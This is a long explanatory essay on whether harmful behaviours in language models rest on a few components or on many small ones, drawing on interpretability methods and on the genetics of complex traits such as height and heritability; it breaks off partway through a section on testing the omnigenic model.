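# Are dangerous behaviors in AI models localized, or spread across many small components?

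## The question, and the concepts it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting one word or word fragment after another. It computes each prediction by arithmetic on stored numbers called weights. A small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and the largest have trillions. An automatic training process adjusted the weights until the predictions were good. No programmer chose them, so when a model refuses a request, deceives a user or recommends something dangerous, there is no line of code to look up. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the weights produce the behavior, but they have not settled how many of a model's parts a given behavior depends on.

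Suppose a model tells a user with chest pain to sleep it off, and an engineer wants to remove the cause of such advice without harming the model's other abilities. If the cause is five attention heads (units of which a model typically has hundreds), the engineer can switch heads off one at a time to find the ones that matter, then disable them. If the cause is fifty thousand weights scattered over every layer, each pushing the answer very slightly toward bad advice, that search fails because switching off any single weight changes too little to notice. Most of those weights probably affect other behaviors too. A component is any part of a model that an experimenter can single out and alter, from one weight up to a whole layer. A behavior is concentrated if few components account for most of it, and spread out if many small ones do.

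The choice of component matters more than the example suggests. In a model whose internal vectors hold 4,096 numbers, a head of ordinary size uses four matrices of 4,096 by 128, or about two million weights. Five heads therefore contain about ten million weights, two hundred times as many as the fifty thousand described as scattered. Because the same behavior can be concentrated when measured in heads and spread out when measured in weights, a claim that it is localized means very little unless the unit is given.

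The answer affects two practical questions. The first, editing, is whether engineers can remove a behavior from a finished model and keep the rest. Small edits can have large effects. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The second, assurance, is whether an inspector who looks inside a model and finds nothing dangerous may certify it as safe. This matters because methods that shape behavior from the outside give only limited guarantees about new situations, as Naseem (2026) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*.

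### How a transformer is built

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much interpretability work relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers usually call this running sum the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into one score for each possible next token.

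The numbers in the running vector, like all other intermediate results, are called activations. The model computes activations anew for each text, while its weights stay fixed after training.

Each layer has an attention part and a part made of neurons. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. A neuron works on one token at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the running vector, applies a simple nonlinear rule (the classic rule turns negative sums into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the running vector. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running vector has numbers.

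The output of the attention part is the sum of its heads' outputs. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out that this is why an experimenter can remove one head on its own. But later layers respond to the sum nonlinearly, so the combined effect of two heads on the model's final answer may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

### Directions, features and superposition

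Individual neurons in large language models seem only rarely to stand for a single concept, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Concepts correspond more often to directions. A direction is a line in the space of a model's activations, and how far an activation lies along it can represent how strongly a concept is present. In the textbook example, which uses word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though one direction carried gender and another royalty.

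Researchers often look for the direction of a chosen concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to distinguish, say, true statements from false ones. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by 29 researchers, that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. A probe detects only correlation, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to show that they affect the output.

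Directions also let a model hold more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, which is what superposition means. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space of many dimensions has room for far more that are almost perpendicular. Write W₁, W₂ and so on for the directions of the concepts, and x₁, x₂ and so on for how strongly each is present. The activation vector is then

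h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

and a later layer can recover the first concept by taking the product of h with W₁:

W₁·h = x₁(W₁·W₁) + x₂(W₁·W₂) + x₃(W₁·W₃) + …

The term with x₁ is the signal and the rest is interference. The interference stays small as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular and few other concepts are present at the same time.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this happening in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network represented more than two, but they interfered with one another. It needed a nonlinear step to filter out the small false readings this caused, and purely linear networks never showed the effect. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this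 carries over to real models.

If it does carry over, each neuron serves several concepts and each concept draws on several neurons. A harmful tendency that followed a single direction exactly would then look spread out to anyone who counted neurons. The same problem affects weights, because each neuron's activation contributes to several features at once, in ways that depend on context. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* lists this among the main obstacles to reading a network's weights like a computer program.

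Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network, trained on a model's activations to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The entries are called features, and many of them match something a person can recognize. The rebuilt activations lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the general text used for a model's first round of training mostly had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats did. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on the data they use to train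 the autoencoder. Goodfire (2026), an interpretability company, splits the model's weights into small parts instead of its activations.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

To ablate a component, an experimenter sets its output to zero or to its average over many texts, then looks at what changes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) did this one head at a time. On one task, 335 of the 336 heads in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, each changed the answer when removed alone. In the larger Qwen3.5-9B, 832 of 896 did. Nearly every part of such a network has some effect on nearly every output, because all the parts add to the same running vector. A changed answer is therefore not enough to identify a head as the cause, and a useful test has to measure how large the effect is and whether it bears on the behavior in question.

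Patching is more selective than zeroing a component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's output with the saved one. If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component handles information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles that information. Patching alters only what differs between the two prompts, whereas zeroing a component might change the output because the model lost track of the language or the grammar.

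The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior, while putting a normal activation into a run on the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behavior, neither looks necessary, because the other still produces it when one is disrupted, but restoring either one brings the behavior back.

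Researchers use such tests to assemble circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given behavior. They check a circuit by disrupting everything outside it and seeing whether the behavior survives. Sharkey and colleagues report that circuits can approximate a model's average performance on a task well but its performance on individual inputs badly.

There is evidence that some behaviors depend on small groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) collected groups that were necessary and sufficient for a prediction on at least ten fresh prompts. The largest class, 42.3% of the groups, dealt with wording, such as completing the phrase "make up", which is very different from deception. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied a broader behavior,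 the language in which a model answers, and found many language-specific neurons throughout the model but none that controlled the output language by itself.

Researchers can sometimes alter a concept by editing one part of a model even when strong evidence places the concept in another part, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). Locating a concept therefore does not settle where to intervene.

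### Fine-tuning, and the terms from genetics

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to give it a new skill or manner. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter trains far fewer numbers. The original weights stay fixed, and training produces only a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the thinnest possible pair has 8,192 trained numbers in total but can change all 16.8 million entries.

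Full fine-tuning leaves an equally widespread trace. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the changes covered every block of weights in the 18 layers of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, for a total of about 100 million numbers. In one experiment, the task was to use the weights of two such copies, without running either model, to determine which was sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user) and where in the network the difference lay.

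Human geneticists asked where the causes of traits lie long before researchers asked the same about behaviors in AI models. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein, a variant is a spot where DNA differs from person to person, and a trait is a characteristic that varies, such as height or the presence of a disease. A genome-wide association study tests each of hundreds of thousands or millions of variants for association with a trait. It does not show how a variant acts, and most of the variants it finds lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome, as *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* notes.

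A provisional set of correspondences between the two fields looks like this:

| Genetics | Language model |
|---|---|
| Variant | Weight |
| Gene | Component larger than a weight, such as a neuron, head or feature |
| Trait | Behavior, such as refusing a request or giving harmful advice |
| Pleiotropy: one gene affects several traits | One component has several roles |
| Epistasis: the joint effect of causes differs from the sum of their separate effects | Redundancy: one component makes up for the loss of another |

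Some of these pairs fit better than others. Redundancy is well documented in transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which start performing a task when an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. In one study the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation revealed only the remaining 30%. Epistasis is broader than redundancy because it also covers causes that strengthen each other. Variants and weights also differ, since a variant is a difference between people and a weight is a number inside one model. This affects how concentration could be measured.

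### Who has generalized from the genetics

In *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked what other stalled fields could learn from genetics. He mainly suggested that they stop looking for the one cause of a thing, or the ten causes, and develop ways of dealing with very many. For depression, he imagined measuring a hundred variables in millions of people and combining them into a single predictive score. He expected this to fail in practice because psychological causes influence one another in a way that genes mostly don't. He also allowed that a few people are depressed almost entirely because they have multiple sclerosis, even though that disease explains very little of depression overall. A behavior in an AI model could likewise have many small causes on most prompts and one dominant cause on a few.

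According to Alexander, genetics recovered because it is simple, though not easy. The genome has three billion base pairs, but each is a discrete unit with one of four values, so researchers could measure them all once the technology was good enough. A network's weights are just as countable, and experimenters can change them at will, which geneticists can't do with people. The difficulty is in finding the right units above the level of individual weights. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neurons, heads and layers are all poor units of analysis, and that how to divide a network correctly is still a central open problem.

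Alexander's essay does not discuss AI, and no published work appears to apply the genetics of complex traits in full to AI safety. Interpretability researchers have borrowed individual terms, such as "model organism" for a network that many groups study in depth. The closest work is Das's "neural genomics" (2025), which describes a model's genotype, phenotype and heritable traits. Das studies what one model passes on to another through fine-tuning, merging or distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs), not how many components produce a single behavior.

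## How genetics went from single genes to thousands of variants

### Candidate genes

In the 1990s measuring DNA was slow and expensive, so researchers looking for genes that influence depression had to pick a few in advance. In these candidate-gene studies, they chose genes with a plausible biological role, picked a variant in each, and checked whether one version was more common among depressed people. The favorite candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that some antidepressants act on. Part of this gene, known as 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version, and the difference was big enough to measure with the methods of the time. Early studies linked this variant to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results.

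In 2003 Caspi and colleagues proposed that studies could easily miss the effect if they ignored stress. They reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people with the short version. Researchers cited their paper more than 8,000 times in fifteen years, and many went looking for similar interactions between genes and circumstances. By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. That paper lists 26 genes for which researchers had pooled results from several studies, and seven of these reached statistical significance.

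*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) cites a review of 103 studies of candidate gene-by-environment interactions from 2000 to 2009. The median sample was 345 people. Of the new findings, 96% were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. We would expect this pattern if most of the findings were false and journals preferred positive results.

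Border and colleagues then tested the candidate genes directly. They searched the literature for genes studied at least ten times in connection with depression and found 18. Their data covered 621,214 people in several samples, and they registered the analysis plan in advance. For 16 of the genes, most papers had studied the same variant. They tested each of those 16 variants against eight measures of depression and looked for interactions with childhood abuse, adult trauma and poverty. Their significance threshold, 0.05 divided by 16, was lenient because it corrected for the number of variants but not for the many tests of each one.

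In the one result that passed, each copy of one version of a variant in the gene COMT was associated with a 1.7% lower score for current symptoms, an effect so small that detecting it reliably would take over 100,000 people. 5-HTTLPR showed no association with depression, either alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were, although one of them, DRD2, had a notable association in one of the two main datasets.

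Defenders of the candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely to detect real effects. Border and colleagues tested this by simulation. Even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been random, their sample would almost certainly have revealed any effect that a study of 1,000 people had a 50% chance of detecting. The same questionnaires also showed clearly that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression by about 65%. Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier findings were false positives, though they called the candidates defensible choices given what psychiatrists knew in the 1990s.

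### Testing every variant

A genome-wide association study does away with the choice of candidates. People have two copies of each chromosome (the sex chromosomes aside), so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version of a variant. Call this number x. For height, the researcher fits the equation

height = a + b·x + (age, sex, ancestry) + remainder

to everyone in the study, then does the same for the next variant, and so on a million times or more. The slope b is the average difference in height that goes with one extra copy. Ancestry has to be in the equation because a version may happen to be more common in a region where people are taller for other reasons, such as diet. Without the correction it would look like a cause of height.

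Each fit yields a p-value, the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if the variant had no association with height. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a million tests would produce about 50,000 hits by chance. Geneticists therefore require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants in the genome.

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighboring variants tend to be inherited together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium. A variant with no effect on height will therefore be associated with height if it lies next to one that has an effect. This correlation lets researchers cover the genome with a sample of variants, but it also means that an association only identifies a region. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* notes that researchers have shown the variant they found to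 be the cause only in exceptional cases. To count separate signals, researchers fit neighboring variants jointly and keep the ones that still contribute when the others are included.

### Why small effects need large samples

The size of study needed to find a variant depends on how much of the trait's variance the variant explains. Let p be the frequency of the version in question. Each person receives two copies at random, so x has variance 2p(1−p), and multiplying x by b multiplies its variance by b². If b is in standard deviations of the trait, the share of variance explained is

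2p(1−p)b².

A version with p = 0.5 and b = 0.02 explains 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, of the variance. Height has a standard deviation of about 7 centimeters, so each copy would add about 1.4 millimeters.

In a study of N people, the test statistic for this variant will average about √(N × 0.0002), with random scatter of about 1. It has to exceed 5.45 to pass the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. To pass four times out of five (the customary 80% power), its average has to be 0.84 higher, at 6.29. That requires 6.29² / 0.0002, or about 198,000 people. Halving the effect quadruples that number. Rarer variants also require larger studies. With the same b but p = 0.01, the study would need 5 million people.

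By the same arithmetic, a study of 345 people could have revealed very little. At the ordinary threshold of 0.05, only an estimate of at least 0.15 standard deviations would count as significant, so any significant result for our variant would overstate its effect more than sevenfold. About 6% of such studies would get a significant result, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect. More than a fifth of the significant results for our variant would point in the wrong direction. Real effects on depression are about this small. In a study of about 480,000 people that Border and colleagues cite, the variant with the strongest signal multiplied the odds of depression by 1.044. Detecting that effect even at the ordinary threshold would take about 34,100 people, roughly a hundred times the median sample of the interaction studies. The same calculation applies to attention heads that researchers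 test on a limited number of prompts.

The formula also shows a limit of association studies. If everyone carries the same version of a gene, p is 1 and the variance explained is zero, even if nobody could grow without that gene. Such a study explains why people differ in height, which is narrower than explaining how a body grows. Ablating an attention head, by contrast, would show whether the model needs it.

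### Missing heritability

Geneticists already had rough estimates of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. The classic method compares identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.9 and those of fraternal twins at 0.5, heritability is twice the difference, or 0.8. The method assumes that identical twins grow up in environments no more similar than those of fraternal twins. Studies of relatives put the heritability of height at about 80%.

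According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three association studies of height covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 places in the genome that together explained about 5% of the variation. Other traits looked similar. In *Nature* in 2008, the journalist Brendan Maher wrote about the heritability that known variants did not explain, calling it "missing heritability". *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio, Collins and colleagues, 2009), a review that came out of a workshop on the "dark matter" of genetic associations at the US genome institute, NHGRI, set out possible sources of this heritability and ways to search for them.

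Some researchers thought the missing causes might be rare variants with large effects, or might lie in repetitive stretches of DNA that the measuring chips could not read. *Lessons from Model Organisms* recounts that others suspected the heritability estimates were too high, because relatives share homes as well as genes and because interactions between genes can also inflate an estimate.

Enlarging the studies seemed to help only slowly. Researchers studied more than 180,000 people and found 180 places in the genome associated with height. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, none accounted for more than 0.11% of the variance in height, and together they explained just over 10%. The researchers estimated that finding all the remaining common variants with effects of similar size would raise the total to only about 16%.

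### Measuring the total without finding the parts

Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, considered whether the chips were already picking up most of the causes, each too weak to pass the significance threshold. To test this, they estimated how much of the variation in height all the variants explained together, without trying to identify individual ones.

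They started with people who were not knowingly related and measured how similar each pair was across 294,831 variants. For persons j and k, the similarity A is the average over all variants of

(xⱼ − 2p)(xₖ − 2p) / 2p(1−p).

An average person carries 2p copies, so a variant adds to A when both people carry more copies than average or both carry fewer. The denominator puts common and rare variants on the same scale. Yang and colleagues then removed people until no pair was more closely related than distant cousins, because close relatives share diets and homes. Among the 3,925 people left, some pairs had, by chance, very slightly more similar DNA than others. If common variants affect height, those pairs should also be slightly closer in height.

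In numbers, the expected squared difference in height between two people is

2V − 2G·A,

where V is the total variance of height and G is the part due to the measured variants. Plotting the squared difference for every pair against A should therefore give a falling line, and its slope and intercept reveal G and V. Yang and colleagues obtained an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01, so G is about 51% of V. They had adjusted A for this plot because the chips track the true causes imperfectly. Their main analysis, which uses the same information more efficiently, gave 45% without the adjustment, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, and 54% with it.

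The 45% was about nine times what the identified variants explained. The calculation in the previous section shows how both figures can be right. Suppose that 2,250 variants, each explaining 0.02% of the variance, together account for the 45%. An association study of 3,925 people has about one chance in 400,000 of detecting any given one, so it would almost certainly detect none of them. The pairwise method can still measure the total variance they explain, because no individual variant has to pass a threshold.

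Yang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap between 45% and 80% to causal variants that the chips tracked badly, probably because many were rarer than the variants on the chip. If the less common version of every causal variant had a frequency below 10%, the estimate would rise to 84%, with a standard error of 16 points. They presented this as consistent with the data but did not claim to have proved it. In simulations with 2,000 or 3,000 causal variants and a known heritability, the method recovered the right total when the causal variants resembled those on the chip, but without the correction its estimate was too low when they were rarer.

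The method's weak point is that some of the "strangers" may be distant relatives with similar surroundings, in which case it would count part of the effect of those surroundings as genetic. Yang and colleagues reasoned that kinship would show on every chromosome, so pairs who were more alike on one would also be more alike on the others. They found no such correlation. A later study of 14,419 African Americans, *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data*, found almost the same figure for height, 44.7%, though the researchers were still concerned that low levels of hidden relatedness could bias such estimates.

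### Finding the parts of height

If Yang and colleagues were right, a large enough association study would find the variants individually. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) combined 281 studies with a total of 5.4 million people. About 250,000 of the nearly 1.4 million variants they tested (18%) individually passed the significance threshold. Most of these were correlated with nearby variants, and joint analysis reduced them to 12,111 separate signals.

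Those 12,111 variants explained 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry who had not taken part in the study. The 2010 joint estimate was 45%, from a sample less than a thousandth the size. Yengo and colleagues then checked whether common variants elsewhere in the genome also contributed, by comparing the regions around the 12,111 variants with the rest of the genome. These regions cover 21% of the genome, but in people of European ancestry they accounted for essentially all the heritability due to common variants, compared with 27% for the regions around a random set of comparable variants.

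Height is influenced by thousands of variants, which cluster in parts of the genome, often near genes whose mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. Twenty-five separate signals lie close together around one such gene, ACAN. The result bears on the omnigenic model, the hypothesis that nearly all genes active in the relevant cells affect a trait. Even with 5.4 million people studied, nearly four-fifths of the genome contributed no detectable heritability for height from common variants. Here too, the choice of unit matters, because height looks much more concentrated by region than by variant.

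A polygenic score, which adds up the 12,111 variants weighted by their effects, explained only about 10 to 20% of the variance in people of other ancestries. The variants had similar effects across groups. Yengo and colleagues think the score probably performed poorly because variant frequencies and the correlations between neighboring variants differ between populations, so a marker that reliably accompanies a causal variant in one population may not do so in another.

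### Whole genomes

Chips mostly read common variants, so the suspicion that rare ones held the missing heritability remained untested until researchers could sequence whole genomes in large numbers. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (published online in November 2025), Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it using the genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They applied a refined version of the joint method to 40 million variants, including some as rare as one in 10,000, and estimated the heritability of 34 traits and diseases. For comparison, they also estimated what they call pedigree heritability, based on how closely 171,446 pairs of relatives in the database resembled each other in the same traits and diseases.

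On average, the sequenced variants accounted for 88% of pedigree heritability, with 68 percentage points from common variants (a frequency of 1% or more) and 20 from rare ones. For 15 traits, the heritability estimates from sequences and from relatives did not differ significantly. For height, the estimate was 71% from sequences and 88% from relatives. For the length of telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, the variants explained only a third of pedigree heritability. The rare-variant share may be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only traits for which they had detected some rare-variant contribution.

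Rare variants accounted for the smaller part of the missing heritability. Protein-coding variants, where one might look first for causes, made up 0.71% of the variants and accounted for 17.5% of the heritability. That was about 25 times their share by number, but more than four-fifths of the heritability was still in the rest of the genome.

Wainschtein and colleagues also searched for individual variants in a larger sample of 452,618 people and found 12,129 associations across the 34 traits. On average, the common variants they identified explained 31% of the heritability due to common variants, and the rare variants they identified explained 11% of the heritability due to rare variants. Researchers therefore still cannot trace most of the heritability that the joint method can measure to specific locations in the genome.

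The strongest single association was a short deletion in the gene ASGR1, which raises the blood level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase by 1.43 standard deviations. That is a large effect for a carrier, but only 0.8% of chromosomes have the deletion, so it explains only about 3% of the variance in the population (2p(1−p)b², where p is the deletion's frequency and b is its effect in standard deviations).

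### The dispute over the total

The 88% figure is a ratio, and much of the argument since has been about its denominator, the heritability estimated from relatives. The sequenced variants gave an average heritability of 28%, and the estimates from relatives in the same database were only slightly higher for most traits. Twin studies usually give much higher estimates, averaging 50 to 60%. Measured against those, the sequenced variants would account for only about half of the heritability.

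The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold, because identical twins have more similar environments than the method assumes. He relies mainly on two methods that use the randomness of inheritance within families. Siblings, for example, share about half of their parents' varying DNA, but by chance some pairs share a little more than others, regardless of how they grew up. If the pairs who share more are also more alike in a trait, genes are the likely reason. A study of siblings and an Icelandic study that accounted for parents' DNA each covered 14 traits, and both put average heritability at about 30%, close to the figure from whole genomes.

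Defenders of the twin estimates see the same result as a victory. Scott Alexander described their position in an Astral Codex Ten post, *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*. For years their opponents had asked why nobody could find the genes if heritability was so high, and now researchers had found most of the genetic contribution by including rare variants. The defenders do not accept the low totals, because the study was meant to compare two estimates and was not the best design for determining either one. They also point out that the UK Biobank's short reasoning test has a reliability of only 0.61. Correcting for this raises the study's heritability estimate for intelligence to as much as 55%.

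Alexander accepts the correction but doubts that it explains much. The study's estimates from relatives average only about 60% of the usual twin estimates, and the shortfall is as large for blood measurements as for test scores. The blood measurements also count against some critics' claim that twin estimates are distorted because people choose partners similar to themselves, since people don't choose partners by white blood cell count. Alexander considers the debate unresolved.

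Gusev's within-family evidence is stronger than comparisons of unrelated people, in which geographic differences can look like genetic effects. He shows this using the whole-genome study's own figures. Before any correction for ancestry or birthplace, the heritability estimates for education and the reasoning test were between 48% and 61%. They fell to between 32% and 34% as the researchers added corrections, and nobody knows whether the last correction was enough or too much. The estimate for height hardly changed. But individual within-family estimates are often very imprecise, and one for education had a standard error larger than the estimate. An average of about 30% across assorted traits does not establish the heritability of any one of them.

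The dispute means that some heritability may have seemed missing only because the estimate of the total was too high. It does not undo the result for height. The joint method found a large total in unrelated people long before anyone could name the variants behind it, so failing to find individual variants does not show that there are none.

Engineers don't have to estimate the total effect of fine-tuning on a model, because restoring all the weights it changed removes everything it added. The causes must therefore lie among those weights. If a search through the heads or neurons one at a time finds nothing, the search either was too weak to detect the effects or covered the wrong kind of component.

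## How many small causes can act through a few

Most of the thousands of genetic variants that affect a trait like height lie near genes with no known connection to it, which puzzled geneticists. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) proposed in *An expanded view of complex traits* that nearly all of these genes affect the trait indirectly, through a much smaller number that affect it directly. They called this the omnigenic model. If language models work similarly, a behavior could depend on tens of thousands of weights whose effects pass through a few activations that an engineer could find and alter.

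### Where the heritability lies

An earlier study estimated that between 71% and 100% of the million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. For height, Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of common variants either have an effect or are correlated with a variant that does, and that more than 100,000 variants have effects of their own. The median variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimeters, about a tenth of the median for variants that passed the significance threshold.

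They then looked at which genes the heritability lay near in schizophrenia and two autoimmune diseases, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. Genes with a relevant function, such as immune genes in Crohn's disease, contributed only modestly more than their number would suggest. In all three diseases, the largest category of genes, those whose proteins bind to other proteins, contributed the most. It mattered much more whether a stretch of DNA was active in the relevant cells. DNA active only in unrelated tissues contributed little or nothing, while DNA active almost everywhere in the body contributed roughly as much as DNA active only in the relevant tissue.

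In schizophrenia, rare variants with large effects clustered in genes that neurons use to communicate, whereas the 108 regions found through common variants showed no significant concentration in any category.

Boyle and colleagues explained all this by a modest number of core genes and a dense network around them. Genes regulate one another, and the network is dense enough that any gene active in a cell is only a few steps from a core gene. A variant that changes the output of a peripheral gene will therefore slightly affect core genes too. Because active genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, these slight effects can add up to more than the effects of variants in the core genes themselves.

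In its strongest form, the model implies that essentially every regulatory variant active in the relevant cells has some effect. That now looks doubtful for height, because Yengo and colleagues traced the heritability from common variants to about a fifth of the genome. But the model's division of genes into core and peripheral could be right even if far fewer genes are involved.

### The effect of a variant as a sum

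The 2017 paper left the definition of a core gene open. *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) defines it as a gene whose product affects the trait by some route other than regulating another gene. Every other gene active in the relevant cells is peripheral. If we knew the sequence of every core gene in a person and how much product each one makes (its expression), the peripheral genes would give us no further information about the trait.

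The effect on the trait of one extra copy of a variant is then

Δ = α₁γ₁ + α₂γ₂ + α₃γ₃ + …

with one term for each core gene. Here α₁ is the change in the expression of core gene 1 that the variant causes, and γ₁ is the change in the trait for each unit of that gene's expression. A variant right beside a core gene usually has one large α. A variant beside a peripheral gene may have a tiny α for many core genes, and since some of the products are positive and others negative, they partly cancel.

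Studies of gene expression support this picture of the αs. Across humans, mice, flies and yeast, distant variants account for roughly 60 to 90% of the heritability of a typical gene's expression, and Liu and colleagues use 70% as a round figure. But when they checked the strongest distant variant for each gene in a sample of 913 people, only a few were significant. A typical gene's expression must therefore depend on a very large number of distant variants with weak effects.

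Suppose all genetic effects on a trait act through three core genes, and one extra unit of expression of any of them raises the trait by one unit, so each γ is 1. Each core gene has a nearby variant that changes its expression by 0.2 per copy. A thousand peripheral genes also have one variant each, which changes the expression of every core gene by 0.01, up or down at random for each core gene. All the variants have a frequency of one half, so by the formula 2p(1−p)b² each adds half the square of its effect on the trait to the trait's variance.

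Each variant beside a core gene has an effect of 0.2 and adds 0.02 to the genetic variance, so the three together add 0.06. The effect of a peripheral variant is the sum of three terms, each plus or minus 0.01. The square of that sum averages 0.0003, so each peripheral variant adds 0.00015 on average, and the thousand together add 0.15. The peripheral variants therefore account for 71% of the genetic variance, even though a typical one has less than a tenth of the effect of a core variant.

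The peripheral share grows if each peripheral variant pushes all the core genes in the same direction, because its effects then add up instead of partly canceling:

| Case | Variance from core variants | Variance from peripheral variants | Peripheral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 core genes, random directions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 71% |
| 3 core genes, same direction | 0.06 | 0.45 | 88% |
| 100 core genes, same direction | 2 | 500 | 99.6% |

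The increase comes from pairs of core genes whose expression rises and falls together. Three core genes form three pairs, but a hundred form 4,950. Liu and colleagues therefore expect peripheral variants to account for about 70% of heritability if core genes vary independently and nearly all of it if they are strongly coordinated. They think coordination is likely but could not show it. In the blood data they examined, genetic correlations between genes were about as likely to be negative as positive. For coordination to have the expected effect, either core genes would have to differ from other genes in this respect, or the correlations would have to be positive between genes that push the trait in the same direction and negative between genes that push it in opposite directions.

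In every row of the table, the variants affect the trait only through the core genes. If an experimenter could hold the expression of those genes fixed, none of the variants would change the trait. With three core genes, an association study would rank the core variants first, but a researcher who added up the variance would wrongly conclude that the trait depended mostly on other genes. With a hundred coordinated core genes, the ranking would be misleading too, because each peripheral variant would have five times the effect of a core variant and so would rank above it.

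Some peripheral genes, which Liu and colleagues call peripheral master regulators, have large effects because they regulate many core genes in the same direction. For instance, a variant that affects the gene KLF14 changes the expression of 385 other genes in fat tissue and is associated with type 2 diabetes. In yeast, *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* (Albert, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) traced 90% of distant regulatory effects to hotspots, regions of the genome that each affect many genes. Some hotspots altered the expression of most genes in the genome. It is unknown whether human cells have hotspots on this scale. If they do, many small effects could pass through a few genes well before they reach the core genes.

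### Tests of the model

For most diseases nobody knows the core genes in advance, which makes the model hard to test. Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021), in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, avoided this problem by studying three substances in the blood whose biology is well understood: urate, a waste product that the kidneys remove; IGF-1, a protein that passes on the signal of growth hormone; and testosterone. They used UK Biobank data on about 318,000 people for urate, 317,000 for IGF-1, and 143,000 women and 146,000 men for testosterone.

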